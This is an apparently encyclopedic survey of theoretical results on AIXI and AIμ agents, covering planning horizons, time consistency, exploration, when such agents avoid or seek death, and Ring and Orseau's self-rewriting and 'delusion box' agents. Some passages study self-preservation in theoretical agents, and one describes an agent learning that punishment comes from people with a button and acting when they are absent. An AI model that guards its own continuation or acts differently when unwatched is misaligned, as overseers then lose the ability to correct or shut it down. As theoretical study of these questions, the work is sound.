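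The change of plan does little harm in this case, and the agent even ends up with a total of 16. The result is much worse if the horizon grows quickly. According to *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, an agent that looks ahead to step k² in step k can perform very poorly. The work-and-holiday environment is an example. If the agent has worked in every step before k, starting its holiday now would earn it (k−1)². Working one more step first would earn it k² − k by step k², which is k−1 more. It therefore postpones its holiday in every step and earns 0, even though its horizon is always finite.

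Even a short horizon of constant length can cause endless delay. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent may cash in once, for 1/2 in step 1, 2/3 in step 2, 3/4 in step 3 and so on. An agent that always considers only the next two rewards prefers 2/3 in the next step to 1/2 now. A step later it prefers 3/4 to 2/3. The same happens at every step, so it never cashes in. In the same environment, an agent with fixed lifetime m waits until step m to cash in, and one that discounts by γ = 0.9 cashes in at step 3.

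The agent with the moving horizon is time-inconsistent, which means that its plans change even when it learns nothing new. To determine which agents avoid this, Lattimore and Hutter write $d^k_t$ for the weight that an agent in step k gives to a reward in step t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

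$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

The weights of future steps may all grow or shrink together as the agent ages, but their ratios must stay the same. Otherwise, the agent will reverse its preference between some pair of rewards. Suppose the agent with h = 12 can choose either a reward of 0.5 in step 12 or a reward of 1 in step 13. In step 1 it prefers the 0.5, since step 13 has weight 0. In step 2 both steps have weight 1, so it prefers the reward of 1.

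A fixed lifetime satisfies the condition, because at every age the weights are 1 up to step m and 0 afterwards. Geometric discounting also satisfies it, since each step of ageing multiplies all future weights by 1/γ. According to *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only consistent kind if weights depend only on the delay. Other kinds can be consistent if the weights may also depend on the agent's age. Power discounting, for example, gives step t, counted from the beginning of the agent's life, the weight $t^{-\beta}$ with β above 1. The agent's effective horizon then grows in proportion to its age, according to *General Discounting versus Average Reward*. Hutter finds this appealing because people of age k rarely plan more than about k years ahead. But such an agent is short-sighted when young. With weights $1/t^2$,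 it would work for a single step in the work-and-holiday environment.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested several discount functions on an approximate version of AIμ in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*. At each step the agent could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1000, which required six consecutive steps. With geometric discounting and γ up to 0.4, it always took the small reward and earned 792 in 200 steps. With γ of 0.6 or more, it always worked and earned 33,000. Under power discounting, it took the small reward for about 100 steps, then mixed the two, and finally only worked. Its plan stayed the same even though its behaviour changed, and the experimenters detected no inconsistent actions.

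They also tried hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 + κ times its delay and is time-inconsistent. At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then start working, so it never started. The value 1.8 deserves little weight, because an exact planner using the stated formula would start at once. Starting at once is worth 1000/10 = 100, since the large reward is then five steps away, while waiting one step is worth only 4 + 1000/11.8, or about 89. The delay must therefore come from the approximate planner or from details of the implementation.

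An agent that knows its horizon will move can do better by treating its later selves as other players in a game. In the cashing-in environment with a horizon of two steps, Lattimore and Hutter find two equilibria: the agent would cash in at any odd step or at any even step. Its first self prefers the even steps, which yield 2/3 instead of 1/2. They also prove that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors, reduce the agent's reward only slightly.

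Hutter was unsure how much the choice of horizon matters once it is long enough. He conjectured that letting the horizon m grow without limit is harmless in environments where distant steps depend only weakly on each other. The work-and-holiday environment does not meet this condition.

### Lifetime and exploration

An agent with more steps left also has more reason to explore, because it can use what it learns for longer. In Hutter's example, an agent looks for low values of an unknown function with two inputs, 0 and 1. Each output is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The agent has tried input 0 and got 2. Input 1 would give 2.5 on average, so an agent that considers only the next step will choose input 0 forever.

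Now suppose the agent has n steps left and wants the lowest possible sum. Trying input 1 adds an extra 0.5 on average at that step. With probability 1/4 the output is 1, and the agent can then reduce the sum by 1 in each of the n−1 steps that follow. The expected reduction is (n−1)/4, which exceeds 0.5 once n is at least 4. With three steps left the agent is indifferent, and with fewer it doesn't explore.

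An agent with no last step may still stop exploring too early. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that discounts geometrically, facing slot machines with unknown odds, has no incentive to explore beyond a certain amount, because the benefits of learning more are too far in the future. It may therefore settle permanently on an inferior machine. A horizon that grows with the agent's age can prevent this under certain conditions, because information becomes more valuable as the horizon grows.

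### When an agent seeks or avoids death

In these examples, the agent's actions don't affect how long it lives. If they do, its behaviour also depends on whether its rewards are positive or negative. Martin and colleagues consider an AIμ agent that can take an action after which it will certainly receive no further percept. This action has value 0, for the reasons given in the previous section. They assume that at least one other action has a value different from 0, and prove two results:

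- If rewards are bounded and never negative, AIμ avoids certain immediate death (Theorem 7). The other action must have a positive value, which is better than 0.
- If rewards are bounded and negative, AIμ seeks certain immediate death (Theorem 8). Every action that keeps it alive has a negative value, which is worse than 0.

The usual range of rewards, from 0 to 1, therefore produces a self-preserving agent, and the range from −1 to 0 produces a suicidal one. If a reward of exactly 0 is possible, an endless series of zeros has the same value as death. Theorem 7 doesn't imply that the agent will avoid smaller risks. If staying put pays 0.1 in each of ten steps, AIμ will prefer an action that kills it with probability 1/2 and otherwise leads to 0.9 in each of ten steps, since the expected total reward is 4.5 for the risky action and 1 for staying put.

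Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a safety mechanism, so that an agent destroys itself once it is able to. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

The change in behaviour is surprising because adding a constant to every reward usually makes no difference. If an agent will collect exactly n more rewards whatever it does, adding c to each of them raises the value of every policy by cn and leaves their order unchanged. If its actions affect its survival, the number of rewards it collects, N, depends on its policy π, and the new value is

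$$V_{\text{new}}(\pi) = V_{\text{old}}(\pi) + c \times E[N \mid \pi]$$

A positive constant therefore favours policies that keep the agent alive for longer, and a negative constant favours those that shorten its life.

Suppose an agent has ten steps left and must choose between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 immediately, and then the agent dies. Action B gives a reward of 0.3 in each of the ten steps. B totals 3 and A totals 1, so the agent chooses B. If we subtract 1 from every reward, B totals 10 × (−0.7) = −7 and A totals 0, so the agent chooses A. The agent prefers A whenever we subtract more than 2/9 from every reward.

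The reversal depends on death keeping its reward of 0 while the other rewards change. If the designer represents death as a state the agent enters, and subtracts 1 from the reward in that state too, A is worth 0 + 9 × (−1) = −9. B is still worth −7, so the agent chooses B, and the difference is 2, as at the start.

A finite lifetime can produce the same reversal without any change to the rewards. With n steps left, B is worth 0.3n and A is still worth 1. The agent therefore chooses to live while it has at least four steps left and takes the fatal action when it has three or fewer.

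## Whether AIXI can come to believe that it will die

AIXI reweighs its hypotheses after every percept, so its estimate of its chance of dying can change with experience. Martin and colleagues treat the semimeasure loss of its whole mixture as its estimate for the next step. This loss is the average of the losses that its hypotheses predict, weighted by the probability AIXI currently assigns to each hypothesis.

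If the true environment is computable and safe, meaning that its probabilities sum to 1 after every history, this estimate tends to 0 (Theorem 9). This is expected because AIXI's predictions converge to the true ones. More surprisingly, the estimate also tends to 0 in dangerous environments.

### Survival as evidence

Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses and gives each a probability of 1/2. They predict the same percepts, except that the agent never dies under the safe hypothesis and has a 10% chance of dying in each step under the risky one. The agent survives n steps with probability $0.9^n$ if the risky hypothesis is true, and with probability 1 if the safe one is. By Bayes' rule, an agent that is still alive after n steps gives the risky hypothesis a probability of $0.9^n/(1+0.9^n)$, and its estimated chance of dying in the next step is a tenth of that.

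| Steps survived | Probability of the risky hypothesis | Estimated chance of death in the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.51% | 0.051% |
| 100 | 0.0027% | 0.00027% |

These numbers are the same whichever hypothesis is true. If the danger is real, the chance of dying in step 51 is still 10%, but an agent that has survived the first 50 steps estimates it at about 1 in 2,000. Only the agent's own death would be evidence for the risky hypothesis, and the agent observes nothing after that. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

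The agent's reasoning is nevertheless correct. If 1,000 such agents live in the safe environment and 1,000 in the risky one, then after 50 steps all of the first group and about five of the second are alive. A survivor that assigns a 0.5% probability to being in the risky environment therefore matches the actual proportion of survivors who are there.

Theorem 10 generalises the example. Every risky environment μ has a safe twin, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which rescales μ's probabilities at each step so that they sum to 1. If μ gives a chance $L_k$ of dying in step k, its twin gives every possible percept in that step $1/(1-L_k)$ times as much probability. After t steps of survival, the ratio of AIXI's weights for the two is therefore

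$$\frac{w_\mu(t)}{w_{\text{norm}}(t)} = \frac{w_\mu(0)}{w_{\text{norm}}(0)} \times (1-L_1)(1-L_2)\cdots(1-L_t)$$

No factor is above 1, so the ratio never rises, and it falls whenever the agent survives a step to which μ assigned a risk of death. A higher starting weight for the risky hypothesis only delays the point at which it falls behind its twin. If its program is 10 bits shorter than its twin's, it starts with 1,024 times the weight, but at a risk of 10% per step, surviving 66 steps cancels that advantage.

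By Theorem 11, if μ is computable, AIXI's estimated chance of death tends to 0 along the sequence of actions it takes, whatever the true risk. The proof compares AIXI's predictions with those of the safe twin. A standard bound for Solomonoff's method limits the expected sum of the squared differences, over all steps, to ln 2 times the length of the shortest program for the twin. Because this sum is finite, the differences tend to 0, so AIXI's predictions approach the twin's, which sum to 1 and leave no probability for death.

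The theorem holds "with μ-probability 1", which is a weak guarantee if the danger persists. At a risk of 10% per step, the agent has no chance of living forever, so any claim about endless lives is trivially true with probability 1. But the proof establishes more than the theorem states, because its bound also covers histories drawn from the safe twin. When the risk is constant, these histories occur with the same frequencies as those of agents that happen to survive.

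The result also depends on AIXI's wide range of hypotheses, and Martin and colleagues do not claim it for agents with other mixtures. For example, if every hypothesis an agent considers includes at least a 5% risk of death per step, its estimate of that risk can never fall below 5%.

AIXI's growing confidence can make it behave very differently from AIμ. Suppose an agent with lifetime 150 can take a safe action that pays 0.4 or a risky one that has a 10% chance of killing it and pays 1 if it survives. AIμ knows the risk, so it takes the safe action until it has eight steps left. The agent with two hypotheses takes the risky action from the start, because it expects 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 9 = 79.5 from always taking it and 60 from always taking the safe one. If it is still alive after 50 steps, it expects about 99.5 from continuing for the other 100, whereas AIμ would expect 9 from the same plan.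 An observer who knows about the danger might conclude that the survivor doesn't mind dying, even though its rewards and lifetime are the same as AIμ's.

### Beliefs about actions never taken

Theorem 11 covers only the actions AIXI takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this limit with an environment in which one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff, after which no percept comes. AIXI takes the safe action in every step. The hypotheses that the jump is fatal and that it is harmless predict the same percepts for that action, so their relative weights never change. If AIXI starts out 50% confident that the jump is fatal, it will still be 50% confident after a million steps.

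This agent is certain that it will survive on its present path, but believes that it might die if it jumped. Martin and colleagues describe such an agent as expecting to live forever without concluding that it is immortal. They call an agent immortal if it would survive whatever it did, which is a stronger condition than planning as if the interaction never ends. An agent can become sure that it is immortal in this sense only by taking risks and surviving.

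Whether the agent stays away from the edge depends on its rewards and initial beliefs. Let p be its probability that the jump is fatal. Staying gives a reward of 0.6 per step, while a harmless jump would give 1 in this step and every later one. With n steps left, the expected total reward is 0.6n for staying and (1−p)n for jumping, so the agent stays if p is above 0.4. An agent with p = 0.3 jumps immediately, and if the jump is fatal, it never discovers its mistake.

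An observer who knows these rewards and sees the agent stay can infer that p is at least 0.4. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the agent learns nothing about the cliff and makes the same choice each time. Knowing the agent's whole policy wouldn't help either. The policy also covers histories in which the agent has jumped and received another percept, but by then any agent with p below 1 has ruled out that the jump is fatal. Agents with p = 0.41 and p = 0.99 therefore have identical policies, although the first thinks the jump is more likely to be harmless than fatal and the second is almost sure it would die. An observer who doesn't know the rewards can infer even less, since an agent with p = 0 would also stay if a harmless jump gave a reward of only 0.5.

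### The objection that AIXI stands outside its world

All this assumes that AIXI's hypotheses can represent its death. Bensinger (2014) argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that they cannot, at least not in a way that would lead AIXI to expect to die. He presents the argument, which draws on the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, as a dialogue with Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. In the standard example, AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens.

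In Bensinger's account, AIXI treats the world as a machine that sends it percepts, and only percepts and actions cross the barrier between AIXI and the world. He calls this barrier Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. AIXI calculates as if it will always choose its next action by the same rule and with its memory intact, whatever happens in the environment. Bensinger thinks that if engineers gave AIXI a sensor to scan its memory chips, it would learn to predict the readings but never conclude that damage to the chips could change how it thinks.

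He also argues that AIXI can't learn about its own death from the deaths of others. People who see others die infer that they will die too, because they take themselves to be the same kind of thing. But AIXI is incomputable and all its hypotheses are computable, so none of them contains AIXI itself. AIXItl, a computable version limited to programs of length up to l and running time up to t, needs far more time than t to run, so none of its hypotheses contains it either.

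Xia suggests that a finite lifetime could stand in for death. Bensinger replies that the programmer chooses that lifetime in advance, while an accident could destroy the agent much earlier. Punishing AIXI as it approaches a cliff might teach it to stay away, but it might also learn that the punishment comes from people with a button, and test the cliff when they are absent. Xia then proposes adding programs that halt to the hypotheses AIXI considers. Bensinger answers that such a program is always longer than some program that prints the same percepts and then keeps running, so AIXI will never strongly expect an end.

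Xia finally suggests that AIXI could predict rewards of 0 forever, just as it might continue 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 with a 2 and then endless zeros. Bensinger grants that AIXI could do this for a countdown. But an agent's history before it reaches a cliff doesn't look like a countdown, and every run of zeros the agent remembers has ended.

*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* raises a similar difficulty for agents whose designers assume that the interaction never halts. If someone switches such an "eternal" agent off and on again, it can infer from its percepts that it has missed something, as a patient can after a coma. However often this happens, the agent experiences only suspensions, which are not enough for it to reason about being switched off permanently. Its designers could give it a very low reward after each suspension, but this might be an inefficient way to teach it caution.

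### How far missing probability answers the objection

AIXI doesn't need special halting programs to represent an end to its percepts. In a comment on Bensinger's post, Hutter's co-author Cole Wyeth points out that the standard mixture already includes programs that stop printing percepts. For example, a program might print a percept each time it finds another pair of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If there are only finitely many such pairs, it will print nothing after the last one.

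Bensinger's claim about length is therefore too strong. A program that continues may often be shorter than one that goes silent, but this depends on the universal machine, and a designer can choose a machine that gives any particular silent program a very short code. Wyeth accepts that the probability of silence eventually approaches zero but sees no reason why silence can't be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases. Theorem 11 supports part of Bensinger's conclusion, since a long-lived AIXI does expect to go on living, but it expects this because it has survived so far, not because it lacks the idea of an end.

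A hypothesis can also predict endless zeros without extrapolating from past rewards. It might simulate a room containing a robot and an anvil, and read AIXI's percepts from the robot's camera and reward wire. If the simulated anvil crushes the camera and wire, the program reads only zeros from then on, although none of its code refers to death. By the equivalence in Theorem 5, AIXI would act on this hypothesis as if its percepts were going to stop. The simulated room still exists after the robot is gone, which answers Bensinger's remark in the comments that a halting program predicts the end of everything, not a world that continues without AIXI.

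The commenter V_V describes hypotheses in which, after a certain action, the world ignores everything AIXI does and a subroutine takes over. AIXI can therefore represent a loss of control over its body, even though its formula assumes that it will go on choosing actions. V_V concedes that the subroutine could only approximate AIXI, and that it is unclear how AIXI would come to weight such hypotheses heavily in a world where some mistakes are irreversible.

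Whether AIXI can represent hypotheses in which an anvil destroys its hardware is easier to settle than how much weight it would give them. The commenter Cyan argues that simplicity favours them, because a program that exempts AIXI's hardware from the ordinary effects of an anvil has to single that hardware out. The commenter itaibn0 replies that every hypothesis must single it out anyway, since AIXI's percepts come from it. But a program that switches to another source of percepts after the anvil falls must also specify that source, which makes it longer than one that keeps reading from AIXI's broken camera.

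Experience of partial damage could help AIXI come to believe that it will die. In a scenario by itaibn0, AIXI runs on several machines in different places, which share their data. Whenever one breaks, AIXI loses its sight and influence there. The simplest generalisation is that it would lose everything if the last one broke. Bensinger's dialogue contains a possible objection, that some people believe partial brain damage impairs the mind while complete destruction frees it. AIXI's past percepts could not refute the corresponding hypothesis about its machines, but that hypothesis would need extra code to describe what happens after the last one breaks.

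According to Wyeth, Hutter expects that the anvil problem will not matter in practice, because an agent with a camera can watch itself act and form a model of its own hardware. Cyan adds that his children would have made mistakes like AIXI's if their parents had not watched them. Bensinger replies to such comparisons that ignorance is different from bias, and that AIXI's prior would mislead it even with unlimited data. He accepts that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI eventually formed a conception of death.

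On the semimeasure account, AIXI can represent the end of its percepts, but it may not give this a sensible probability before it first picks up an anvil. Theorem 11 guarantees nothing about that action, because it lies off the path taken so far. AIXI's estimate depends on the universal machine and on what it has learned about similar objects, and Wyeth and Hutter found no strong reason to expect missing probability to track real danger. Bensinger's objection is therefore more convincing as a doubt about AIXI's prior than as a claim that AIXI cannot conceive of death.

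### Agents that the environment can rewrite

Other researchers have changed the agent instead of reinterpreting its beliefs. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) places the agent's program inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it. A separate, infinitely fast computer runs whatever program the environment returns. In this model, the agent dies when another program replaces it, even if percepts keep arriving.

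This requires a different way of planning. AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action in every later step, whereas Ring and Orseau's agent lets the program c that the environment has returned choose the next action:

$$V_k(h, a_k) = \sum_{e_k} P(e_k \mid h, a_k)\left[\,r_k + V_{k+1}(h',\, c(h'))\,\right]$$

Here h is the history and h′ is the same history with $a_k$ and $e_k$ added. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 but replaces the agent with a program that earns nothing, while action B gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves the agent intact. With ten steps left, a planner that overlooks the replacement expects to take A ten times and earn 10, but it will earn only 1. Ring and Orseau's rule gives A its correct value of 1, so the agent takes B nine times and A in the last step, for a total of 5.5. AIXI could reach the same plan only by believing a hypothesis like V_V's, in which its actions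 stop having an effect after A.

Ring and Orseau also describe a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original code. In one environment, action 0 deletes its program for one step and then restores it. They argue that once the agent considers this effect sufficiently probable, it will never take action 0 again. Like AIXI at the cliff, it therefore won't find out if the action later becomes harmless.

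The main result of "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" concerns a reward-maximising agent with a "delusion box", a device that lets it set its own percepts. The agent can use the box to give itself the maximum reward in every step as long as its code is intact. In the special case the paper analyses, the agent's code can only be replaced by a program that sets the box to give no reward. The optimal reward-maximiser therefore behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent, and an observer can't tell from its behaviour whether it values survival for its own sake.

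The environment may also alter what an agent remembers. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) shows that in some environments that can do this, only truly random behaviour can be optimal. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes further and defines a measure of intelligence for agents whose computations the environment itself performs.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) doubt that this last approach makes enough assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence. They accept that AIXI is a Cartesian dualist and compare it to someone playing a video game, who doesn't think events in the game could change how they make decisions. The most direct repair is an agent they call joint AIXI, which uses a single universal distribution to predict both its actions and its percepts.

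Joint AIXI can fail to learn a simple environment in which each percept copies the agent's last action. For some action sequences, the probability it gives to the full correct percept sequence tends to 0, while AIXI's own mixture keeps that probability above a fixed positive number. These action sequences are incomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. They prove that normalising the distribution lets joint AIXI learn any deterministic environment. But normalisation also removes the missing probability, which Martin and colleagues interpret as the agent's belief in its death. The normalised agent could still expect to enter a permanent death state, but it couldn't expect its percepts to end.

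Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses may consult a "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about machines that use the oracle. Reflective AIXI can therefore consider hypotheses that include agents as powerful as itself, which removes one of Bensinger's obstacles. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with agents that predict their own actions. Such an agent favours simpler hypotheses, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so it expects others to resemble it.

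Meulemans and colleagues use this resemblance to explain cooperation, but the resemblance could also help an agent learn about its own death. Surviving still lowers the weight of dangerous hypotheses, as it does for AIXI, but the agent can also see others die. Suppose the agent in the table has survived 50 steps when it sees a twin die, and both of its hypotheses apply equally to the twin and to itself. The twin's death had probability 0 under the safe hypothesis, so the agent rules that hypothesis out, and its estimate of its own chance of dying in the next step rises from 0.05% to 10%.

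## Whether an environment can tell a mortal agent from an immortal one

Suppose an observer knows everything about an agent except its lifetime. The agent is an AIμ agent, so it knows its environment. The observer knows this too, and also knows that the agent weights all the rewards it counts equally and how it breaks ties. The only open question is whether the agent stops counting rewards after some step m or never stops. An immortal agent here compares actions by the largest total reward that each could lead to in an endless future. (If the agent's beliefs or discounting are also unknown, the inference is much harder.)

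Proofs and examples without a named source are worked out here from these definitions and do not come from the literature.

### A test for each lifetime

For any finite lifetime m, there is an environment in which the agent makes a single choice, in step 1, between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 in step m+1. All other rewards are 0. An agent with lifetime m takes the 1 because the delayed reward comes one step too late to be worth anything to it. An immortal agent waits for the 2. So for every finite m, some environment lets an observer tell the two agents apart in step 1, without waiting until step m+1.

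The same test distinguishes a lifetime of m steps from any longer one, since an agent that lives to step m+1 or beyond also waits. Such tests can therefore measure a lifetime. If the observer knows that the lifetime is between 1 and 1,024 steps and can test fresh copies of the agent, ten tests are enough, because each one halves the range.

The proof of the consistency theorem in *Time Consistent Discounting* relies on a similar choice, between a reward $r_1$ at time $t_1$ and a reward $r_2$ at time $t_2$. If two sets of weights lead to the same choice for all rewards and times, they must be proportional. The theorem is about one agent at different ages, but this step also applies to two different agents. Weights for different lifetimes are never proportional to each other.

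### Environments that separate nothing

In many environments, an agent's behaviour shows nothing about its lifetime. The greedy action is the one with the highest immediate expected reward. If it also leaves the agent at least as well off afterwards as any other action would, however many steps remain, it is best for every lifetime. Hutter's sequence-prediction task is an example. Another would be a job in which performing improves the agent's skill as much as practising does. Lifetime can affect the agent's choices only if the agent sometimes has to give up reward now to get more later.

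In other environments, an agent's lifetime affects its behaviour only near the end of that lifetime. Hutter's series of independent games is an example. Suppose each game lasts exactly 50 steps and gives a reward only in the last step. Agents with lifetimes of 1,000 and 2,000 steps play identically for the first 1,000 steps. An agent with a lifetime of 980 steps plays as they do for the first 950, but is then indifferent between all moves, because the next game's reward would come in step 1,000, after its lifetime ends.

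### One environment for every lifetime

The delayed-reward environments provide a test for each finite lifetime, but not a single test that works for all of them. If the delayed reward comes in step 1,001, the test separates an immortal agent from all agents with lifetimes up to 1,000, but an agent with lifetime 1,001 also waits. Whatever delay the observer chooses, there are infinitely many longer lifetimes that the test cannot distinguish from immortality.

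The work-and-holiday environment establishes the stronger claim. Every mortal agent that lives long enough to work at all eventually stops working, and an immortal agent never does. (A lifetime of 1 leaves nothing to gain from work, so the observer has to know how such an agent breaks ties.) The moment at which the agent stops also gives an estimate of its lifetime. Working s steps earns the smaller of s² and m−s. Comparing this with s−1 and s+1 steps of work shows that s is best when

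$$s^2 - s + 1 \le m \le s^2 + s + 1$$

with a tie at each end of the range. If an agent stops after 10 steps of work, its lifetime is therefore between 91 and 111.

If an agent may cash in only once, for a reward of 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and so on, its behaviour reveals its lifetime exactly. An agent with lifetime m cashes in at step m. An immortal agent never cashes in, because it could always get a larger reward by waiting.

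The disadvantage of these tests is that the observer has to wait. An agent with lifetime 1,034 cashes in at step 1,034, but stops working after 32 steps in the work-and-holiday environment. We can shorten the wait by making the holiday grow faster. If s steps of work earn $2^s$ steps of holiday, the same agent stops after 10 steps. But the wait still grows with the lifetime, so no fixed number of steps is enough for all mortal agents.

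### Confirming mortality and immortality

Formal learning theory studies which questions observation can settle. Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, call a hypothesis verifiable if some method never makes an error and eventually arrives at the hypothesis whenever it is true. A hypothesis is refutable if its negation is verifiable, and decidable if it is both verifiable and refutable. For someone watching an unknown program run, the hypothesis that it will halt is verifiable but not refutable.

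In the cashing-in environment, mortality corresponds to halting. If the agent is mortal, the observer will eventually see it cash in, which proves it is mortal. If it is immortal, it waits forever, but at every step its record so far matches that of a mortal agent with a longer lifetime. Mortality can therefore be verified but not refuted, and the reverse holds for immortality. The hypothesis that the lifetime is exactly 1,000 is decidable, because by step 1,000 the observer will have seen whether the agent cashed in at the right moment.

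The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes a problem with the same structure, based on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Either all emeralds are green, or for some time t, those examined before t are green and the rest are blue. An observer can verify any particular t by seeing the colour change, but can never verify that all emeralds are green.

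The observer can still eventually settle on the correct answer, whichever agent it is watching, by guessing "immortal" for as long as the agent waits and switching to "lifetime m" if the agent cashes in at step m. This guess changes at most once. If the agent is immortal, the guess is correct from the start, but the observer never learns that it is final. An observer who instead always guesses that the agent will cash in at the next step is wrong forever about an immortal agent.

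Background knowledge also affects what an observer can verify. If every mortal agent under consideration lives at most a million steps, a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 at step 1,000,001 decides the question immediately.

### Why a cleverer choice does not help

An observer without such a bound cannot find a choice that an immortal agent makes one way and every mortal agent makes another, if rewards are never negative and the immortal agent strictly prefers one of the options.

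Let $V_m(a)$ be the largest expected total reward up to step m that an agent can get by starting with action a, and let $V_\infty(a)$ be the least upper bound on what it can get in an endless future. Suppose $V_\infty(a) > V_\infty(b)$, so the immortal agent prefers a to b.

1. Some plan π that starts with a has an endless total $V_\infty^\pi$ greater than $V_\infty(b)$. Otherwise $V_\infty(a)$ could not be greater than $V_\infty(b)$.
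2. The total that π earns up to step m, $V_m^\pi$, approaches $V_\infty^\pi$ as m grows. It is therefore greater than $V_\infty(b)$ for every m from some lifetime M onwards.
3. For every m, $V_m(b)$ is at most $V_\infty(b)$. An immortal agent could follow the same plan for m steps, and later rewards could not reduce its total.

For every lifetime m of at least M, this gives

$$V_m(a) \ge V_m^\pi > V_\infty(b) \ge V_m(b)$$

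so every mortal agent with such a lifetime also prefers a.

The argument extends from one choice to a whole experiment. If there are finitely many actions and percepts, only finitely many histories are possible in the first T steps. Each history has its own threshold M, and the largest of these is sufficient for all of them. Agents with lifetimes above it respond as the immortal agent does to every history in those T steps, including histories that never occur. In the work-and-holiday environment, for example, every agent with a lifetime above 9,901 works for at least the first 100 steps. Running several experiments on copies of the agent doesn't rule out all mortal agents, because a finite number of thresholds has a largest one.

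Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, proves a result of this kind for discounted rewards, the "turnpike theorem", in environments with finitely many states and actions. Suppose one planner has k steps left, another plans forever, and both discount geometrically. There is a number K such that, whenever k is at least K, every action that is best for the finite planner is also best for the endless one. To prove this, Piunovskiy finds the smallest gap in value, over all states, between a best action and one that is not best, then chooses K large enough that the finite and endless values differ by less than half that gap.

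In these environments, a single K works for every state, so a finite horizon can affect behaviour only near the end. If K is 20 and each state has only one best action, a planner with a horizon of a million steps acts like one with an infinite horizon until about the last 20 steps. The work-and-holiday environment, which has no discounting and needs infinitely many states to keep track of the work done, doesn't have this property. There, an agent with a lifetime of 10,100 steps departs from the immortal agent's behaviour as early as step 101.

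The condition that rewards are never negative is essential. Suppose that in step 1 an agent can take a prize of 0.5, which ends the game. If it declines, it can borrow once, in any step, which gives it a reward of 1 in that step and −2 in the next. A mortal agent, however long its lifetime, declines the prize and borrows in its last step, so that the repayment falls after its lifetime. An immortal agent would have to repay, so it takes the prize, and this single choice proves that it is immortal. Point 3 of the proof fails here because the immortal agent can't copy the mortal agent's plan without later receiving the −2. AIXI's rewards usually lie between 0 and 1, which rules out such loans.

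### Ties and infinite totals

The proof also assumes that the immortal agent strictly prefers one action. Suppose instead that action a gives a reward of 1 immediately, while action b tosses a coin at each step, starting now, and gives a reward of 1 at the first heads. An agent with lifetime m expects $1 - 2^{-m}$ from b, which is less than 1, so every mortal agent takes a. The immortal agent expects exactly 1 from both. If it breaks the tie by choosing b, that one choice proves that it is immortal.

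A designer could arrange this by giving b the earlier name, since Hutter suggests resolving ties by taking whichever option comes first alphabetically. Piunovskiy notes that in the discounted case, too, an action may be among the best for a planner with an infinite horizon but not be best for any finite horizon.

But this test is fragile. If b's reward is 1.000001 instead of 1, the immortal agent strictly prefers b, but so does every agent with a lifetime of 20 or more. The test also requires an agent that can recognise exact ties, which Leike and Hutter found difficult for AIXI. An agent with a lifetime of only 20 may take b if it accepts any action within a millionth of the best.

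Infinite totals are a more serious exception, because comparing them doesn't determine what an immortal agent should do. The overtaking criterion, a common way to extend the comparison, ranks one plan above another if its running total is larger from some step onwards. For example, earning 1 in every step overtakes earning 1 in every second step.

If an agent uses the overtaking criterion to choose once between two fixed streams of rewards, its choice cannot reveal that it is immortal, because one stream overtakes the other exactly when all agents with sufficiently long lifetimes prefer it. The choice can reveal immortality if the agent has further choices to make. Suppose a worker can sign a contract in step 1 that pays 3 in that step and 2 in every later step. Without the contract, it earns 2 per step until it quits. It earns 4 in the step in which it quits and nothing afterwards.

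| Plan | Total reward after n steps |
|---|---|
| Sign the contract | 2n + 1 |
| Quit in step n | 2n + 2 |
| Never sign and never quit | 2n |
| Quit in an earlier step t | 2t + 2 |

An agent with lifetime m does best to quit in step m, which earns it 1 more than the contract would, so every mortal agent declines the contract. An immortal agent that uses the overtaking criterion signs it, because the contract is 1 ahead of never quitting, and by step t+1 it has overtaken any plan to quit in step t. Signing therefore proves that an agent is immortal, in an environment whose rewards are bounded and never negative.

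This result depends on how we define an immortal agent. Hutter's immortal agent takes an action that agents with arbitrarily long lifetimes would take, so it declines the contract too. It then never quits and ends up with 1 less than the contract would have given it.

Under Hutter's definition, behaviour can also reveal immortality when the best action keeps changing with the lifetime. Suppose an agent chooses between stream A, which gives rewards of 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, and stream B, which gives 3 in the first step and 2 in every later step. With n steps left, B totals 2n+1, while A totals 2n+2 if n is odd and 2n if n is even. The agent therefore chooses A if n is odd and B if n is even, so a single choice reveals only whether n is odd or even. But if the agent gets the same choice again in the next step, and the rewards from both chosen streams are added together, every mortal agent with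 a lifetime of at least 2 chooses differently the second time. Hutter's immortal agent may choose A both times, because in each step there are arbitrarily long-lived agents that would choose A. It does so if ties are broken alphabetically.

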